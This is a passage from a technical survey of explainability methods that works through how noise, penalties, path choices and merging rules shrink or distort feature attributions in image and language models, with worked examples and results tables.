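where Δ is the true difference in average importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. As Δ approaches zero, the required number grows without limit. If two features are exactly equal in expectation, their averages will almost never be equal in a finite sample, and two separate ensembles will still rank them in opposite orders half the time. The user therefore has to declare a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable, and the paper provides a statistical test for this.

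Stability of this kind does not make an explanation more faithful to any one model. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so training can produce either 2·x1 or 2·x2. At (1,1) with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second. When one feature is removed at a time, each model's own scores have an infidelity of 0, but their average, (1, 1), has an infidelity of 1 for either model. The average correctly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may be what a scientist studying the data wants, but a rejected loan applicant needs to know about the model that made the decision. For cases like the applicant's, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning that the model's scores are unstable.

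## What is gained and lost by shrinking some contributions?

A damped rule directly shrinks selected contributions, usually because its designers consider them noise, whereas averaging reduces the influence of a misleading measurement only by mixing it with others. Damping can make a saliency map steadier and easier to read, but it can also shrink the contribution of something the model uses.

### Noise as a filter

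SmoothGrad's noise damps each part of the output according to how fast that part oscillates. Suppose the output contains a wave sin(2πwx), where the frequency w is the number of full waves per unit of x. This frequency describes how the output changes as a single pixel gets brighter, and has nothing to do with fine detail across the image. The effect of Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ follows in three steps:

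1. The derivative of the wave is 2πw·cos(2πwx).
2. At a noisy copy, the cosine becomes cos(2πwx)·cos(2πwε) − sin(2πwx)·sin(2πwε).
3. The noise is symmetric, so sin(2πwε) averages to zero, while cos(2πwε) averages to exp(−2π²σ²w²).

The SmoothGrad score is therefore the plain gradient times exp(−2π²σ²w²). In a model that combines many waves, each one gets its own factor.

The two waves in f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1·sin(20πx) have the same peak slope, 2π, but the second changes the output only a tenth as much. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 keeps 82% of the first wave's gradient and about three billionths of the second's. This is a clear gain here, but the amount of shrinkage depends only on frequency and noise level. If the fast wave had the larger amplitude, the same averaging would still erase its gradient, and the score would miss most of the model's response to x.

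Mehrpanah and colleagues describe combining gradients with noise as a band-pass filter. The gradient multiplies a wave of frequency w by 2πw, which favours high frequencies, and the noise removes the highest ones. For SmoothGrad, their combined effect is largest at w = 1/(2πσ), which is about 1.6 for σ = 0.1 and 16 for σ = 0.01. Changing the noise level changes which part of the model the map describes, and can reverse the ranking of two inputs. The table shows this for f = sin(2πx1) + 0.11·sin(20πx2) at (0,0).

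| Noise σ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared, exact | SmoothGrad-Squared, product of spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6.28, 6.91) | (39.5, 47.8) | (39.5, 47.8) |
| 0.1 | (5.16, 0.00) | (28.7, 23.9) | (17.9, 0.00) |
| 0.3 | (1.06, 0.00) | (19.8, 23.9) | (0.03, 0.00) |

The last column uses the formula that Mehrpanah and colleagues give for squared gradients, scaled to match the exact scores without noise:

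E[g²] = 4π² · ∫ w² · S_f(w) · S_√p(w) dw

Here S_f(w) is the strength of frequency w in the model, p is the probability density of the noise, and S_√p is the same measure for √p. The formula predicts that noise removes high frequencies from squared gradients too, but this does not happen in the exact scores.

The error comes from one step in the derivation. The mean square is the integral of (g·√p)², and the spectrum of a product is not the product of the spectra. The derivation treats the product as a convolution, a sliding weighted average, for which the spectra do multiply. In effect, it averages neighbouring gradients before squaring them, so opposite signs cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared squares first and avoids this cancellation. For a single wave at its steepest point, the exact score is

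½ · (2πw)² · (1 + exp(−8π²σ²w²))

so noise can remove at most half of it, however high the frequency.

This also affects their proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory rankings. The proof compares two equally strong waves of different frequencies, but under the exact formula the higher-frequency wave always scores higher at its steepest point. The conclusion still holds, because in the table x2 ranks first without noise, second at σ = 0.1 and first again at σ = 0.3.

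### SpectralLens

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to avoid an arbitrary noise level. One picks the level at which the filter best matches an estimate of the model's spectrum. The other, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared over many levels:

φᵢ = E_σ [ E_ε [ gᵢ(x + ε)² ] ]

They draw the noise level σ uniformly between zero and a maximum, which they set just below the level at which the classifier's uncertainty stops rising normally with the noise. The table gives deletion areas on ImageNet photographs, and lower areas are better.

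| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.174 | 0.298 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, usual noise level | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, chosen noise level | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

SpectralLens was best on the transformer, but on ResNet-50 ordinary squared SmoothGrad beat both proposals. On the transformer, squaring raised SmoothGrad's area under the insertion curve, where higher is better, from 0.230 to 0.375. Choosing the noise level raised it further to 0.412, matching RISE.

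SpectralLens also requires choosing a range of noise levels instead of a single level. In the two-wave example, averaging over levels up to 0.1 gives (35.3, 26.3), and averaging over levels up to 1 gives (21.7, 24.1), so the ranking reverses again.

Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that removing patches instead of single pixels during evaluation smooths the test across the image, much as noise smooths the map. A test with large patches may therefore fail to penalise a map for lacking fine detail.

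### Measuring what smoothing removes

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in a follow-up study, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They describe a smoothed map as the gradient of a substitute model, and define the "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the substitute's gradients and the original model's. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from the change in the map's average spatial frequency.

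On a small convolutional network, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.286. When the network was trained with a smoother activation function, with no kink at zero, its plain gradient had a frequency of only 0.202, and SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.196. Much of the apparent noise in the first network's gradient therefore came from sharp changes in the function that network had learned. On a pretrained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a much larger gap than SmoothGrad (0.130 against 0.017).

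These figures measure distance from the plain gradient, which has a gap of zero by definition. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the plain gradient gives the only feature a score of 0, and this would be rated perfectly faithful because the gap is zero. The estimate also doesn't depend on where in the image the scores lie, so moving a whole map sideways would not change it.

An explanation can also become more stable without becoming more faithful. In a spectral analysis of explanation results, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) identify stability and sensitivity to the target as two distinct factors in explanation quality. Extra noise may improve stability while making maps for different classes more alike.

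### Penalties in LIME

LIME shrinks its scores by penalising the coefficients of its linear fit. In the running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3, an unpenalised fit to all eight masks with equal weights gives the Banzhaf scores (1.75, 0.75, 0.75). Each mask value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. Using coefficients b instead of the unpenalised scores β therefore raises the mean squared error by ¼·Σ(bᵢ − βᵢ)².

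A ridge penalty adds λ·Σbᵢ² to the error, and a lasso penalty adds λ·Σ|bᵢ|. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Ridge: bᵢ = βᵢ / (1 + 4λ)

Lasso: bᵢ = sign(βᵢ) · max(0, |βᵢ| − 2λ)

A ridge penalty of 0.25 halves every score, to (0.875, 0.375, 0.375), and keeps the ranking the same. A lasso penalty of 0.4 subtracts 0.8 from each score and sets any negative result to zero, which gives (0.95, 0, 0). The lasso map lists fewer features, but it leaves out two that affect the output, since removing either one would lower it by 3.

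If the model also had a fourth feature, x4, that it ignored, the lasso would give x2, x3 and x4 the same score. Under the original scores, the insertion test restores x1, x2, x3 and x4 in that order and gets outputs of 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4, an area of 2. If the three tied features are restored in random order instead, the average area falls to 1.6.

A cutoff also makes the selected features sensitive to chance. A feature with a true score of 0.75 is absent from the lasso map above, but a sampling error of 0.1 would bring it back. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this instability on breast cancer data by running LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest. Each run drew 1,000 new synthetic points and used the lasso to select five features, but only three features appeared consistently. Random sampling causes the variation, and *S-LIME* argues that the lasso adds to it by making spurious selections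 more likely.

### Distance weights make the penalty stronger

LIME's kernel weights, which favour masks close to the original input, multiply the squared errors but leave the penalty unchanged, so small weights make the penalty relatively stronger. If every mask had a weight of q, the ridge score would be

bᵢ = βᵢ / (1 + 4λ/q)

With λ = 0.25 and q = 0.01, the running model's scores shrink to about (0.017, 0.007, 0.007). *GLIME* (2023) identifies this shrinkage as a cause of LIME's instability. When the kernel is narrow, most sampled masks get tiny weights, so the penalty dominates and pushes the scores toward zero. The paper proposes GLIME-Binomial, which samples masks close to the input more often instead of giving distant masks small weights. It converges to the same scores as LIME with far fewer samples.

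*OptiLIME* (2020) argues that LIME needs no ridge penalty, because LIME gets its data directly from the model, whereas a penalty is useful when it can protect a fit against noisy data. The paper shows that LIME's default penalty of 1 severely distorts the coefficients, especially when the kernel is narrow.

The effect of a penalty of 1 depends on the number of masks and their weights, though. If the fit sums the errors over n masks instead of averaging them, the divisor becomes 1 + 4λ/(nq). With 1,000 masks, a penalty of 1 shrinks the scores by only 0.8% if the weights are 0.5, but by 80% if they are 0.001. The argument against any penalty also assumes plenty of masks, because an unpenalised fit has no unique solution when there are fewer masks than features.

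When LIME is fit to every possible mask of an image, a ridge penalty cannot reverse the order of two scores. LIME weights each mask only by how many patches it keeps, so every patch has the same role in the fit and the penalty shrinks all differences between scores by the same factor. A small random sample of masks breaks this symmetry, so the order may change.

### Ignoring the flat part of a path

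*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that Integrated Gradients is meant to overcome saturation by including the steep parts of the path. But it also adds up gradients from the flat parts, where the output barely changes. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) argues that these gradients are low-quality, and shows an example where the gradient from 2% of the way along the path gives an excellent map by itself.

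A flat output does not mean that the individual gradients are zero. The slope of the output along the path is

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · gᵢ

so large positive and negative terms can cancel. Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies each gradient by this slope before adding:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ · (df/dα) dα

In the running model, the slope is 1 + 9α², which rises from 1 at the baseline to 10 at the input. The scores are (10.4, 6.4, 6.4). They sum to 23.2 instead of 4, and doubling the model's output would quadruple them, so they are useful for ranking features but not for measuring contributions. IDGI, which divides each change in output in proportion to squared gradients, also ignores flat steps, but its scores add up to the correct total.

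Both methods can lose real effects. An example is f = 2·x1 − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.5) at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output rises to 1 in the first half and stays there in the second, because increases in x2 then cancel the effect of increases in x1.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 2 | 0 |
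| IDGI | 1 | 0 |

The model has no interactions, so each feature has a clear contribution, and Integrated Gradients computes both correctly. Removing x2 would raise the output from 1 to 2. The other two methods miss this effect because x2 acts only where the total output is flat. Flat stretches can contain noise or real opposing evidence, depending on the model, and the slope of the output cannot distinguish them.

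### Steering the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps the gradients unweighted but changes the path. At each step, it moves only a subset of pixels towards their final values, starting with those with the smallest gradients. This avoids steep regions that might add noise. Like every path method, it is additive. For N features, the path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line, and its steps cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

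In the running model, steering can give one feature all the credit for an interaction. At the baseline, x1 has a gradient of 1 and x2 and x3 have gradients of 0, so x2 and x3 move first. Their gradients stay at zero until x1 moves, so x1 gets credit for the whole change and the scores are (4, 0, 0). These scores sum correctly but suggest that x2 and x3 do not matter. SAMP, the path method designed to concentrate scores on a few features, steers the opposite way, towards large predicted effects. Starting from the baseline, its basic steps would move x1 first and give either (1, 0, 3) or (1, 3, 0), depending on how it breaks the tie between x2 and x3.

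*Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) compared Guided Integrated Gradients with ordinary Integrated Gradients on six ImageNet classifiers. The correlations in the table are faithfulness correlations.

| Classifier | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, guided | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, guided | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
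| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

VGG-16 was the only model on which steering improved all three measures. On ConvNeXt-T, it greatly improved insertion but made deletion worse. The correlations are also hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues report absolute values, so a map that predicted the opposite of every effect would score as well as a correct one.

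The guided path did not make the output rise more steadily, either. For five of the six classifiers, the rank correlation between position on the path and the model's confidence was about 0.45 on the guided path and 0.69 to 0.88 on the straight line.

Choi and colleagues avoid saturation by changing the baseline instead. Their method, UNI, gives a copy of the model one training step that makes it worse at classifying the image. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original model respond as the altered copy does, and uses the changed image as the baseline. Confidence rose almost steadily from this baseline, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Insertion areas were 0.56 to 0.71, higher than for either method in the table on all six classifiers. Because the baseline is close to the image, the scores explain the effect of a small change, which may not suit a user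 who wants to know how the prediction differs from that for a black image.

### Leakage between layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network as "relevance", and each neuron divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to their contributions zᵢ. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

Rᵢ = R · zᵢ / (Σₖ zₖ + ε)

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of 3 and 1. With ε = 0, its inputs get relevances of 3 and 1. With ε = 1, they get 2.4 and 0.8, and the remaining 0.8 of the neuron's relevance is lost.

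The constant ε prevents extreme scores when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the plain rule splits a relevance of 4 into scores of 120 and −116, while ε = 1 gives 10.9 and −10.5. But extreme scores aren't always wrong. If the neuron sets negative totals to zero and the network multiplies its output by 40, removing the second input raises the network's output by 116, which matches the input's score of −116. Removing the first input lowers the output by only 4, far less than its score of 120.

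According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), ε absorbs relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states that it makes maps sparser and less noisy, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) that a larger ε leaves relevance only on the stronger connections. Within one neuron, though, ε shrinks every connection by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The selection happens between neurons, because those with small totals lose a larger share of their relevance.

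Shrinking contributions can reverse a ranking even in a linear model. For example, a network can compute f = 4·x1 + 5·x2 with one neuron for 4·x1 and another for 0.5·x2, whose output is then multiplied by 10. At (1,1), if the rule uses ε = 1 for these two neurons, x1 gets 3.2 and x2 gets 1.67, even though x2 contributes more to f. If the second neuron computes 5·x2 directly, x2 gets 4.17 and ranks first. The two networks compute the same function, so the difference comes entirely from the internal scale.

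Depending on its size, ε either just keeps the calculation numerically stable or also substantially reduces the relevance. Arras and colleagues used 0.001, which removes 2% of the relevance from a neuron with a total of 0.05. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1, a relatively large value, for a smoother result. This removes 67% of the relevance from the same neuron.

The sign of the constant matters too. If a neuron's total is −2, adding 1 gives −1, which doubles the relevance instead of shrinking it. Arras and colleagues avoid this by giving ε the same sign as the total. In networks that set negative totals to zero, this problem arises mainly at the output layer, where a regression model can predict a negative number.

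Sarpong and Commey state that layer-wise relevance propagation is additive by construction. This is true of the plain rule in a network without biases. The epsilon rule breaks additivity, and biases can also absorb relevance.

### A discount on interactions

GRALIS, which combines Shapley weights with gradients along a path, shrinks interactions more when they involve more features. Fanale proves that when the model is a sum of products of distinct features, GRALIS gives an interaction among d features only 1/d of its value.

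Two factors produce this discount. A feature gets credit only when it is added after the other d − 1 features, which happens with probability 1/d. Its gradient, averaged while all d features move together from the baseline, is 1/d of its final value. Multiplying the two factors gives each feature 1/d² of the interaction, so all d features together get 1/d.

The running model's interaction is worth 3, so each of the three features gets 1/3 from it. Without weighting by distance, the scores are (1.33, 0.33, 0.33), which sum to 2 instead of 4. For three features, this discount is stronger than the Banzhaf value's, keeping a third of the interaction in total compared with 75%. For ten features it is weaker, keeping 10% compared with about 2%.

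The missing amount is informative because Fanale's formula relates it exactly to the interactions, and it is zero in a model without any. But it cannot identify which interactions are present, since a missing amount of 2 could come from a three-way interaction worth 3 or a two-way interaction worth 4.

The discount can also change which feature looks most important. For x1 + 3·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), the Shapley values are (1, 1.5, 1.5), but GRALIS gives (1, 0.75, 0.75). GRALIS therefore ranks x1 first, even though removing it lowers the output by only 1, compared with 3 for removing x2 or x3.

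### Which tests detect damping?

Deletion, insertion and ROAR use only the ranking of the scores, so they cannot detect a ridge penalty that shrinks every score equally. Faithfulness correlation cannot detect it either, but infidelity can, as can checking whether the scores sum to the change in output. The other forms of damping can alter the ranking.

| Form of damping | Ranking | Sum of scores |
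|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, exact fit with equal weights | stays the same | shrinks |
| Lasso penalty | low scores tie at zero | usually shrinks |
| Gaussian noise | can reverse | not fixed, since SmoothGrad is not additive |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | can reverse | no longer matches the output |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | can reverse | stays correct |
| Epsilon rule | can reverse between neurons | usually shrinks |
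| GRALIS discount | can reverse | wrong if features interact |

The sum check can't detect the change made by Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves credit between features without changing their total. The ranking tests may detect it, but such a change can raise a method's score as easily as lower it. For instance, SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than SmoothGrad under ROAR, even though squaring before averaging stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling, which is how SmoothGrad shrinks some contributions.

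Infidelity can also improve when scores shrink. Averaged over all seven ways of removing at least one feature from the running model, the gradient scores (4, 3, 3) have an infidelity of 9. Halving them reduces it to 1.43, because the original scores count the interaction several times when features are removed together. Halving the Banzhaf scores raises infidelity from 3.21 to 7.05, because they were already too small. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the gradient scores have an infidelity of 0, and any shrinkage makes them worse.

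## Which rules hold up on language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. A colour pixel has three values, but a token in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. A gradient method computes a derivative for each value, and the user must merge these derivatives into one score per token to explain an answer. The user may also have to merge token scores into sentence scores and combine the scores computed for each token in the answer. Masking methods don't need to merge embedding dimensions, because they remove whole tokens or sentences.

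### Merging the embedding

Suppose a gradient method gives two tokens these values in three embedding dimensions:

| Token | Values | Signed sum | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (4, −3, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| "good" | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 |

The sum ranks "good" first and the norm ranks "not" first. A signed mean gives the same ranking as the sum, because every token has the same number of dimensions.

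If the value for each embedding dimension is its gradient times its input, the sum of a token's values estimates how far the output would fall if the token's whole embedding were zero. As with colour channels, summing keeps an additive map additive, but values of opposite sign can cancel. Taking a norm prevents this cancellation but hides whether the token supports the output.

The norm of gradient times input also depends on the choice of coordinates. For an embedding of (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, −1), the elementwise products are (1, −1), which have a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the embedding into (1.41, 0) and the gradient into (0, −1.41), so both products and their norm are 0. A network that undoes the rotation in its first layer gives the same outputs, so this norm can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Rotation doesn't change the sum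 of the products or the norm of the plain gradient.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares the signed mean with the norm on two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) on English text, averaged over five selection sizes between 1% and 50% of the tokens. The last column shows the correlation between a sentence's importance scores and those of its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

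| Method | Merging rule | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | mean of absolute values | 0.308 | 0.259 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | norm | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.57 |
| Gradient times input | signed mean | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | norm | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | signed mean | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | norm | 0.310 | 0.267 | 0.61 |
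| Layer activations | norm | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.70 |

They tested eight attribution methods and tried both merging rules on five of them, explaining either the top prediction, as in the table, or the training loss. The norm beat the mean on comprehensiveness in eight of the ten comparisons, but on sufficiency each rule did better in five. Scores also differed little across all the methods, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency.

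Zaman and Belinkov trusted the translation test more because it removes no words and so creates no unnatural inputs. The norm scored much higher on that test for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But layer activations, which do not depend on the prediction being explained, scored higher than Integrated Gradients. A map can therefore do well on this test by marking the same words whatever the model predicts, so the norm's higher scores are weak evidence that norms are more faithful.

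### Does multiplying by the input help?

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It measures the probability of the correct next token in two tests, first with the embeddings of the top-scored tokens set to zero, then with all other embeddings set to zero. The table shows the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so higher is better.

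| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Multiplying by the input helped greatly on reading comprehension but hardly at all on film reviews, and it made the scores worse on factual statements. With four other models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families included, gradient times input beat the plain gradient in eight of eleven combinations of model and dataset, and Integrated Gradients beat both in all eleven. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, Integrated Gradients still did slightly worse than random, with 9.1 against 9.8.

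Because the test sets embeddings to zero, it probably favours methods that measure contributions from a baseline of zero.

Jantsch and colleagues' own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, passes a vector for the correct token back through the network. Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that reaches it. This signed sum gave the best results in the table, although the 2022 study had mostly favoured norms.

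During the backward pass, the method must divide credit between the factors of each product, because these models repeatedly multiply one value by another. If a content value of 3 is multiplied by a gate value of 2, the result is 6. Gradient times input credits each factor with 6, for a total of 12. Layer-wise Target Propagation credits each factor with half of the result, or 3, which matches the Shapley value.

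How the credit was divided made a large difference. In a separate test on film reviews, splitting the credit equally gave a total of 38.3. The total fell to 27.4 when all the credit went to the content, and to 6.5 when it all went to the gates and the attention pattern.

Even with equal shares, the scores do not sum exactly to the output, because Layer-wise Target Propagation approximates the step that computes attention weights. The normalised gap between the sum of its scores and the output was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient. The method also did not perform best in every test, scoring 26.3 on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, while average attention scored 31.9.

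### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests for language models use the scores themselves instead of only their order. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score, then measure how much the model's predictions change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this favours maps with high average scores, because the test keeps more of the text for those maps.

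On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 on the original sufficiency measure, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients kept an average of 18 words and got 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept an average of 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

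(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i, between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the tokens on average. Taking their square roots gives 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60% without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, the choice between gradient methods mattered much less than in the previous experiment. The new experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five datasets. Multiplying the gradient by the input changed the average sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores by at most 0.004 on either model, and Integrated Gradients stayed within 0.014 of the plain gradient. Importance scores between 0 and 1 cannot show that a token lowers the output, so methods lose any advantage they get from signs here.

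In each attention layer, Grad-ELLM multiplies a token's values by the gradient and by a measure of how well the token matches the position used for the prediction. It then sums over dimensions, sets negative totals to zero as Grad-CAM does, and combines the layers. Values of opposite sign can therefore cancel within a layer but not between layers.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, 0.919 on the first and 0.520 on the second, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The 0.919 depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. On the other four datasets, it averaged 0.550, behind DeepLIFT (0.552), last-layer attention (0.567) and Value Zeroing, a masking method (0.568). On the second model, even random importance scores reached 0.499, the same as Integrated Gradients.

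Most methods beat random scores only when the target was to keep more than half the text. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need the surrounding words as context, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Deleting words or replacing them

The result can also depend on how a tester removes the text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the top-scored 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They measured how much of the original prediction remained:

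retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer, and "empty" means the prompt without the text. The same measurement was repeated with 50 random token sets of the same size. A map's win rate is the share of those sets it beats.

They tested seven language models on four English datasets. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.2.

| Map and task | Deletion | Replacement |
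|---|---|---|
| Attention, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient, same task | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Attention, film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

On the first task, attention narrowly beat the gradient under deletion but lost by 41 points under replacement. Switching the removal method moved five of attention's 28 model-dataset combinations across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. For most models, replacement gave higher win rates on the long film reviews, probably because deleting 80% of a review leaves badly broken text.

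Under deletion, 18 of 56 maps had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradient maps. Basu and Chakraborty call these maps "anti-faithful", but 16 of the 18 had win rates above 40%, so most were only slightly worse than random. Ties also count as losses, so a map that was no better than chance could fall a little below 50%.

### From tokens to sentences

For a long document, a user usually wants to know which sentences mattered. If the token scores are additive, summing them within each sentence is the natural choice, because the sentence scores still add up to the change in output. But sums favour long sentences. Twenty tokens with scores of 0.1 sum to 2, while three tokens with scores of 0.5 sum to 1.5. Averaging reverses this order. Sums favour long sentences even more when the token scores are norms, because norms can't be negative, so noise in irrelevant tokens adds up instead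 of cancelling.

A model's tokenizer also affects how many tokens share a word's score. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that splitting words into many pieces dilutes the scores. Dilution is not the only factor in their results, since GPT-2 had a win rate of 66% in Hindi, where its tokenizer produced 8.1 times as many tokens, but only 15.8% in French, where it produced 1.8 times as many.

Masking a whole sentence avoids the choice between sums and averages. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way:

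1. Generate an answer from the full document.
2. Make random copies of the document that each keep about half its sentences.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would give the same answer, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remain, with a lasso penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

The remaining coefficients are the sentence scores. Log-odds are useful because a long answer has a very low probability even when the document supports it. On this scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts about as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with 32 to 256 copies. With the penalty, the method can estimate the scores from fewer copies than there are sentences, provided that only a few sentences matter.

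ContextCite is therefore LIME with equal weights, applied to sentences. With every possible mask and no penalty, its scores would be the Banzhaf values of the log-odds. They show which sentences the answer depends on, but not how their effects combine. Suppose two sentences raise the log-odds by 4 only when both are present. Each gets a score of 2. Each would also get 2 if they stated the same fact and either one alone were enough to raise the log-odds by 4. A reader checking a citation would need both sentences in the first case but only one in the second.

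### From one output token to a whole answer

A gradient method usually explains one output token at a time. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So if a method is linear in the model, its scores for the whole answer are the sums of its scores for each token's log-probability.

However, this sum covers only the direct effect of the prompt on each token. Suppose a document leads a model to answer "New York". Once the model has written "New", it may predict "York" without using the document again, so an explanation of "York" gives most of the importance to "New". Tracing "York" back to the document also requires the scores for "New".

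Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow these indirect routes. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to one. It then multiplies the scores along every route back to the prompt and adds up the routes. If A is the table of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is

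Y = A · (I − A)⁻¹

Suppose the first generated token depends entirely on prompt sentence 1. For the second generated token, the direct scores are 0.1 for sentence 1, 0.3 for sentence 2 and 0.6 for the first generated token. These scores rank sentence 2 above sentence 1. CAGE adds the 0.6 to sentence 1's score, which raises it to 0.7 and puts sentence 1 above sentence 2.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with summing direct scores for five attribution methods. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and three datasets that required several steps of reasoning. CAGE improved the results by up to 40% on average and by 134% in the best case.

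The rescaling makes each generated token's prompt scores nonnegative and sum to 1, but it discards negative scores and the scores' overall size. Raw scores of 3 and −2 become 1 and 0, so a sentence that counted against a token is treated as irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz argue that keeping negative scores would make the totals unstable. Raw scores of 0.003 and 0.001 become 0.75 and 0.25, as do 3 and 1, so a token that barely depends on anything passes on as much influence as one that depends strongly on the prompt.

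### Predicting the effects of internal features

Researchers also use these rules to score parts of the model, where they can check a score by changing the part it describes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive on any given text. They trained two classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then scored the features' contributions to each classifier.

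Each feature's real effect was measured by increasing its activity and recording the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects for 116 features. An asterisk marks correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

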